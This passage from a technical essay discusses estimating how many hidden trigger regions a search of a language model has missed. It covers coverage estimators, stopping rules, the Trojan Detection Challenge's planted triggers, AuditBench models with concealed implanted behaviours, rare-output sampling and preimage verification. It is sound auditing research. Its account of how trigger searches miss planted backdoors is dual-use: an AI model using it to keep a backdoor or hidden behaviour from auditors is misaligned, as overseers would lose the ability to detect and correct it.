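where f₂ is the number found exactly twice. The total is then 12 + 6 = 18.

This estimate would be about right if all the rare regions were equally easy to find. Six unseen regions with a 2% chance each would account for the whole 12%. If their chances differ, the expected number of unseen regions is higher, so 18 is an estimated minimum, which would vary by chance from one search to another.

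The real total could be far higher. Suppose there are 120 regions that each have a 0.1% chance of being found in a given search. Fifty searches would find about six of them once and rarely find any of them twice. With the six regions found more often, the total would be 126. The Good–Turing estimate would still be accurate, because the next search would have about an 11% chance of finding an unseen region.

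A related formula predicts how many new regions further searches will find. If the extra searches number t times those already done, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

For 25 more searches, t = 0.5 and the estimate is about 2.2 new regions. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) warns that the formula can become unstable when t is above 1. In this example, 100 more searches give t = 2, and the region found 16 times contributes −2¹⁶. The estimate is then about minus 70,000 new regions.

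### When the assumptions fail

These estimates assume that the searches are independent and that each region's chance of being found stays the same. Many methods in earlier sections break both assumptions.

If a population method keeps two descendants of every prompt, each find may count twice. No region in the table would then have been found exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 12% to zero without any new evidence. A chain stuck in one region also makes the estimate misleadingly low.

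A search steered away from its earlier finds has the opposite problem. If only 50 regions exist and the search visits each of them once, the estimated chance of finding a new region next is 100%, even though none is left. Software testers face this difficulty with fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically and often favour variations on inputs that did something new. *STADS* (2018) applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to fuzzing and investigates the size of the resulting bias and how to correct it.

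A simple precaution is to set aside part of the budget for independent random restarts and calculate the estimates from those alone. The steered search can still find extra regions.

Even then, the estimate measures the share of searches that would end in undiscovered regions, which can differ greatly from the share of the behaviour's probability that those regions hold. In the toy landscape, about one climb in 91 ends on the steep-sided hill C. A searcher who has found only A and B therefore has about a 1% chance of finding something new on the next climb, even though C holds nearly half of the probability. A region that the search can't reach adds nothing to the estimate.

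The counts also depend on the criterion for treating two finds as the same region. Under a very strict criterion, all 50 finds might differ. The estimated chance of a new region would then be 100%, and Chao1 would give no finite total because f₂ would be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the two estimators to samples from language models. With a coarse criterion that merges items whose overlap is at least a quarter of their combined content, Chao1 estimates a total of about 191 for one task and 550 for another. Because the samples came in groups, the paper averages its curves over 150 random orderings, but it notes that shuffling doesn't make the draws independent.

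### When to stop restarting

*Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (Boender and Rinnooy Kan, 1985) uses such counts to decide when to stop a series of random restarts. The paper is about finding the lowest points of a function, but the mathematics is the same for peaks.

Neither the number of peaks nor their basin shares are known. Choosing the number of peaks that makes the results most probable doesn't work, because the answer is always infinity. Boender and Rinnooy Kan instead begin with a prior in which every number of peaks is equally likely and, for a given number, so is every way of dividing the space into basin shares. After n searches have found w different peaks, this gives:

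- expected number of peaks: w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2)
- chance that the next search finds a new one: w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1))
- chance that all of them have been found: the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w.

Their simplest rule is to stop when the expected number rounds to w. The table shows what happens if the searches keep finding only the same 12 peaks.

| Searches | Expected number of peaks | Chance next is new | Chance all are found |
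|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.3 | 6.4% | 4% |
| 126 | 13.4 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 327 | 12.5 | 0.15% | 62% |
| 3,042 | 12.05 | 0.002% | 95% |

The rule stops at 327 searches, when there is still a 38% chance that at least one peak is missing. It requires a little over 2w² searches when w peaks have been found, or about 20,300 for 100 peaks.

They also derived rules that weigh the effort of searching against the loss from missing a peak. For instance, if finding a new peak is worth 100 searches, it makes sense to continue until the chance that the next search finds one falls to 1%. With 12 peaks, that takes 126 searches.

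Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested four such rules on seven standard functions with two to ten minima. The most cautious rule applies a fixed penalty if any minimum is missing. On the function with ten minima, only this rule kept the search running long enough to find the last one, but the search then went on for twice as long as necessary.

Their formulas use only the number of searches and the number of different peaks found. If 50 searches find 12 peaks, the formulas give a 6.4% chance that the next search will find a new one, however often each peak was found. The Good–Turing estimate also uses the number of peaks found exactly once, so it gives 12% if six peaks were found once and zero if every peak was found at least four times.

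The prior also makes very small basins unlikely. With 12 peaks, it implies an average share of 0.7% for the smallest basin. A hidden trigger might have a share of one in a million, and the rule would almost certainly stop the search before finding it. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) proposes three later rules, one of which estimates how much of the search space the restarts have covered. Tiny basins would be a problem for these too, since the results contain no trace of a peak that no restart has reached.

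### Planted triggers

Another way to measure coverage is to plant regions in a model and see how many a search recovers. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, did this with language models. It aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023).

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a competition whose organisers trained each model to produce 100 target texts, with ten different trigger texts for each target. Entrants received the model, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

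The organisers scored entries in two ways. Recall took each planted trigger, found the most similar one among the entrant's guesses for that target, and averaged these similarities. The other score measured how closely the text that the model produced from each guess matched the target. Both used BLEU, a measure of overlap in short sequences of words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller of the two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters:

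| Method | Output match | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA, a baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ, a baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT, a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |

All six methods use gradients to choose tokens. The winning team's guesses produced the targets almost perfectly, but their recall was hardly better than chance. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share a few common word sequences with the planted triggers. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.14 as the baseline and so reports a gain of 0.027 for the best method, but there is no gain if the baseline is 0.17.

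The searches found unintended triggers, texts that produce a target although nobody trained the model to respond to them. A search can therefore succeed on every target and still miss the triggers someone planted. A developer who trained the model to ignore the triggers the search found could easily leave the planted ones working.

But low recall doesn't show that the searches missed the planted regions. BLEU compares wording, and two texts with few words in common can belong to the same region. Maloyan and colleagues also found that many planted triggers weren't local optima, so a search that started from one could find a better trigger nearby. If each step of that search changes one token and raises the score, the better trigger belongs to the same region as the planted one. An optimiser would tend to return the better trigger, which would add little to its measured recall. The organisers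 tried to fix this in the models for the final phase and partly succeeded.

Maloyan and colleagues found that starting from a known trigger for one target greatly sped up the search for another target's trigger, even when the texts had nothing obvious in common. They suggest that a connected surface might link the triggers. If so, the planted triggers may be easier to reach from each other than from random text, and an estimate based on random restarts would be of little use for counting them.

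Later tests also use known answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the research programme's test rounds on language models and its work on reconstructing triggers. Graham and colleagues' hidden passwords, which EPO rarely recovered, are another example. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, that the models don't disclose when asked. The known answer here is the hidden behaviour, so finding it doesn't require listing every input that elicits it.

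To test coverage, researchers should plant several triggers of different kinds for one behaviour and score each find by its region instead of its wording. If a search reached seven of ten planted regions, its estimated coverage would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. This estimate would apply only to natural regions about as easy to reach as the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues raise the possibility that some triggers are provably undiscoverable under cryptographic assumptions, although published work had shown this only for toy models.

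### Exact samples of a rare behaviour

A searcher who can draw enough random samples doesn't need to plant anything. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million times on each of 20 prompts, limiting each response to 50 tokens. They checked all one billion responses for seven easily recognised features, including a Chinese character, a mention of goblins and a word repeated three times in a row.

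The benchmark uses 21 of the 140 pairs of prompt and feature as tasks. The probability that a response shows the feature ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 across these tasks. The responses that show the feature are exact samples from the model's own distribution restricted to such responses, which the paper calls the posterior. A method must build a sampler that produces the feature at least 10% of the time, and the benchmark compares the sampler's successful responses with the exact samples.

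The comparison uses the KL divergence in both directions. Write p_S for the posterior and q_S for the distribution of the sampler's successes:

- coverage (forward KL): the average of log[p_S(y)/q_S(y)] over responses y from the posterior
- realism (reverse KL): the average of log[q_S(y)/p_S(y)] over the sampler's successes.

Lower is better for both reverse and forward KL, and zero means a perfect match. In the toy landscape without hill C, hill A holds 10/11 of the probability above the threshold and hill B holds 1/11. A sampler that draws correctly from A but never from B has a reverse KL of log(11/10), or about 0.1, which is almost a perfect score. Its forward KL is infinite because B is missing. Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution at 50, which would make the forward KL about 4.5.

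One study compared low-compute methods, such as adding a system prompt or a steering vector, with methods that train the model. The low-compute methods stopped improving much after about 100,000 inferences (each inference generates or scores one response). Fine-tuning the model on true examples kept improving and matched them after about a million. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work was clearly more efficient.

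The next table gives the forward and reverse KL from single runs on four tasks. The single prompt scored best among 1,024 candidates written by a language model, and the mixture uses up to 16 of these candidates. CTL leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its next-token probabilities.

| Feature | Probability | Fine-tuning | CTL | Single prompt | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
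| Em dash | 2.5% | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 11.2 / 16.0 | 10.0 / 14.3 |
| Goblin | 0.011% | 2.3 / 3.0 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 8.3 / 11.2 | 7.2 / 9.9 |
| Profanity | 0.006% | 3.1 / 4.3 | 20.3 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 14.2 / 22.5 |
| Mention of ChatGPT | 0.005% | 2.6 / 2.6 | 23.7 / 3.9 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 13.0 / 9.5 |

A search for distinct regions could fail the way CTL did on mentions of ChatGPT. CTL's responses were fairly realistic and 83% of them had the feature, but they covered the posterior poorly. Nobody could have seen this from the success rate or from reading the responses.

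Success rate can also be a poor measure of realism. On the em-dash task, the prompt with the highest success rate told the model to use dashes as section markers. It worked 99% of the time, but its divergences were 23.0 and 32.9. The best signal for choosing prompts was an estimate of the reverse KL, which rewards realism but doesn't directly reward coverage.

Mixing prompts improves coverage. Each response in a mixture comes from one of the chosen prompts, picked at random with more weight on prompts whose responses look more realistic. Across all 108 pairs with at least 500 successes, these mixtures had a lower forward KL than the best single prompt and about the same reverse KL. Using more than 16 prompts helped little.

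A serious drawback of fine-tuning is that it needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to find. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes, on average, 100,000 random responses per example. Xun and colleagues used three million of their four million inferences to draw responses, which gives about 30 examples for the rarest task. The trained model did generalise, however, since on every task it beat a sampler that only repeated the training examples.

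Poor coverage also distorts estimates of how common a behaviour is. To estimate this accurately, importance sampling needs a number of draws roughly equal to e^KL divided by the sampler's success rate, where KL is the forward divergence. With a divergence of 10 and a success rate of 20%, that is about 110,000 draws. Samplers with too few draws mostly underestimated the probability. The best method's estimates were still off by a factor of about four on average, or a little over three when combined with the original model.

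The benchmark is a weak test of whether a sampler finds small regions. It compares each sampler with 250 exact responses, and a kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the posterior has a 78% chance of not appearing among them. If it appeared once, a sampler that missed it would add at most 0.2 to its forward KL. Xun and colleagues say they care about covering the bulk of the posterior, which is a different goal from finding every region.

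PosteriorBench also keeps the prompt fixed, so it measures coverage of responses, not inputs. To extend it to prompts, Xun and colleagues suggest using a language model that simulates users. The reference distribution would then be over pairs of a simulated prompt and the model's response, and the exact samples would show which prompts lead to the behaviour. An investigator agent tries to learn a similar distribution for a given output.

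Such a sample would make the Good–Turing estimate much more useful. The samples would be independent draws from the reference distribution, so the share of regions found once would estimate how much of the behaviour's probability lies in regions the search missed, rather than how much of the total basin size does. The estimate would still leave out any prompt that the simulated users never write.

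This extension is likely to be harder than the original benchmark. Xun and colleagues tried two behaviours that needed a language model as judge, such as falsely claiming to have a body, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on them, although part of the increase in KL comes from summing it over the tokens of a longer response.

### Proof in small networks

Only a proof can show that no region is missing. In neural network verification, the preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to any of them. *PREMAP* (2024) contrasts computing a preimage with the more common yes-or-no task of checking whether every input in some area gives a permitted output.

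The exact preimage is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers bound it. An under-approximation contains only inputs that certainly give the output, while an over-approximation contains every input that could. Together, they can prove that regions are separate. If an over-approximation consists of several pieces with gaps between them, no region can extend from one piece to another, and every piece that contains an input from the under-approximation holds at least one region.

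An invented network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how the bounds work. It has two hidden neurons, and its score is

s(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

with a threshold of 0.5. Over the whole range, a straight line bounds each neuron from above: max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1. This is above the threshold everywhere, so it rules nothing out.

The verifier then splits the range at zero. When x is above zero, the second neuron is always off and the score is exactly x. When x is below zero, the score is −x. The score therefore exceeds the threshold only when x is below −0.5 or above 0.5, which proves there are exactly two regions. This strategy of splitting the space and tightening the bounds in each part is called branch and bound.

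*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates the idea with a network that assigns each position on a map to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "parking lot 1" is the area the network assigns to that lot, and comparing it with the real lot would show where the network is wrong.

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute over-approximations with an algorithm called INVPROP, which can be combined with branch and bound. They use it to find safe regions for a control system and to detect unfamiliar inputs. INVPROP also helped to verify the robustness of a network with 167,000 neurons, but that was a yes-or-no check, and mapping every input that gives an output is much harder.

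Splitting quickly becomes impractical as the number of input dimensions grows. Cutting every dimension in half once gives about a million boxes in 20 dimensions and about 10³⁰⁸² in the 10,240 dimensions of a 20-token soft prompt. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits, but the problem is still #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a Boolean formula.

For this reason, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, settle for statistical guarantees. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains a collection of decision trees to propose input regions, then refines those regions by further sampling. It gives guarantees on purity, the share of a proposed region that has the property, and on how much of the preimage the regions cover. Checking the purity of a single region takes fairly few samples. If 299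 random points from the region all have the property, it is at least 99% pure with 95% confidence. Coverage is harder to establish for a rare behaviour, because random samples may contain no examples for the trees to learn from.

Exact preimage methods are far from scaling to large language models, but a searcher can still count regions exactly within a restricted set of prompts. For example, the template "What is a × b?", with a and b whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, contains a million prompts. A searcher can run a small model on all of them and link the prompts above the threshold that differ by one permitted edit. Each connected group is then one region within that template.
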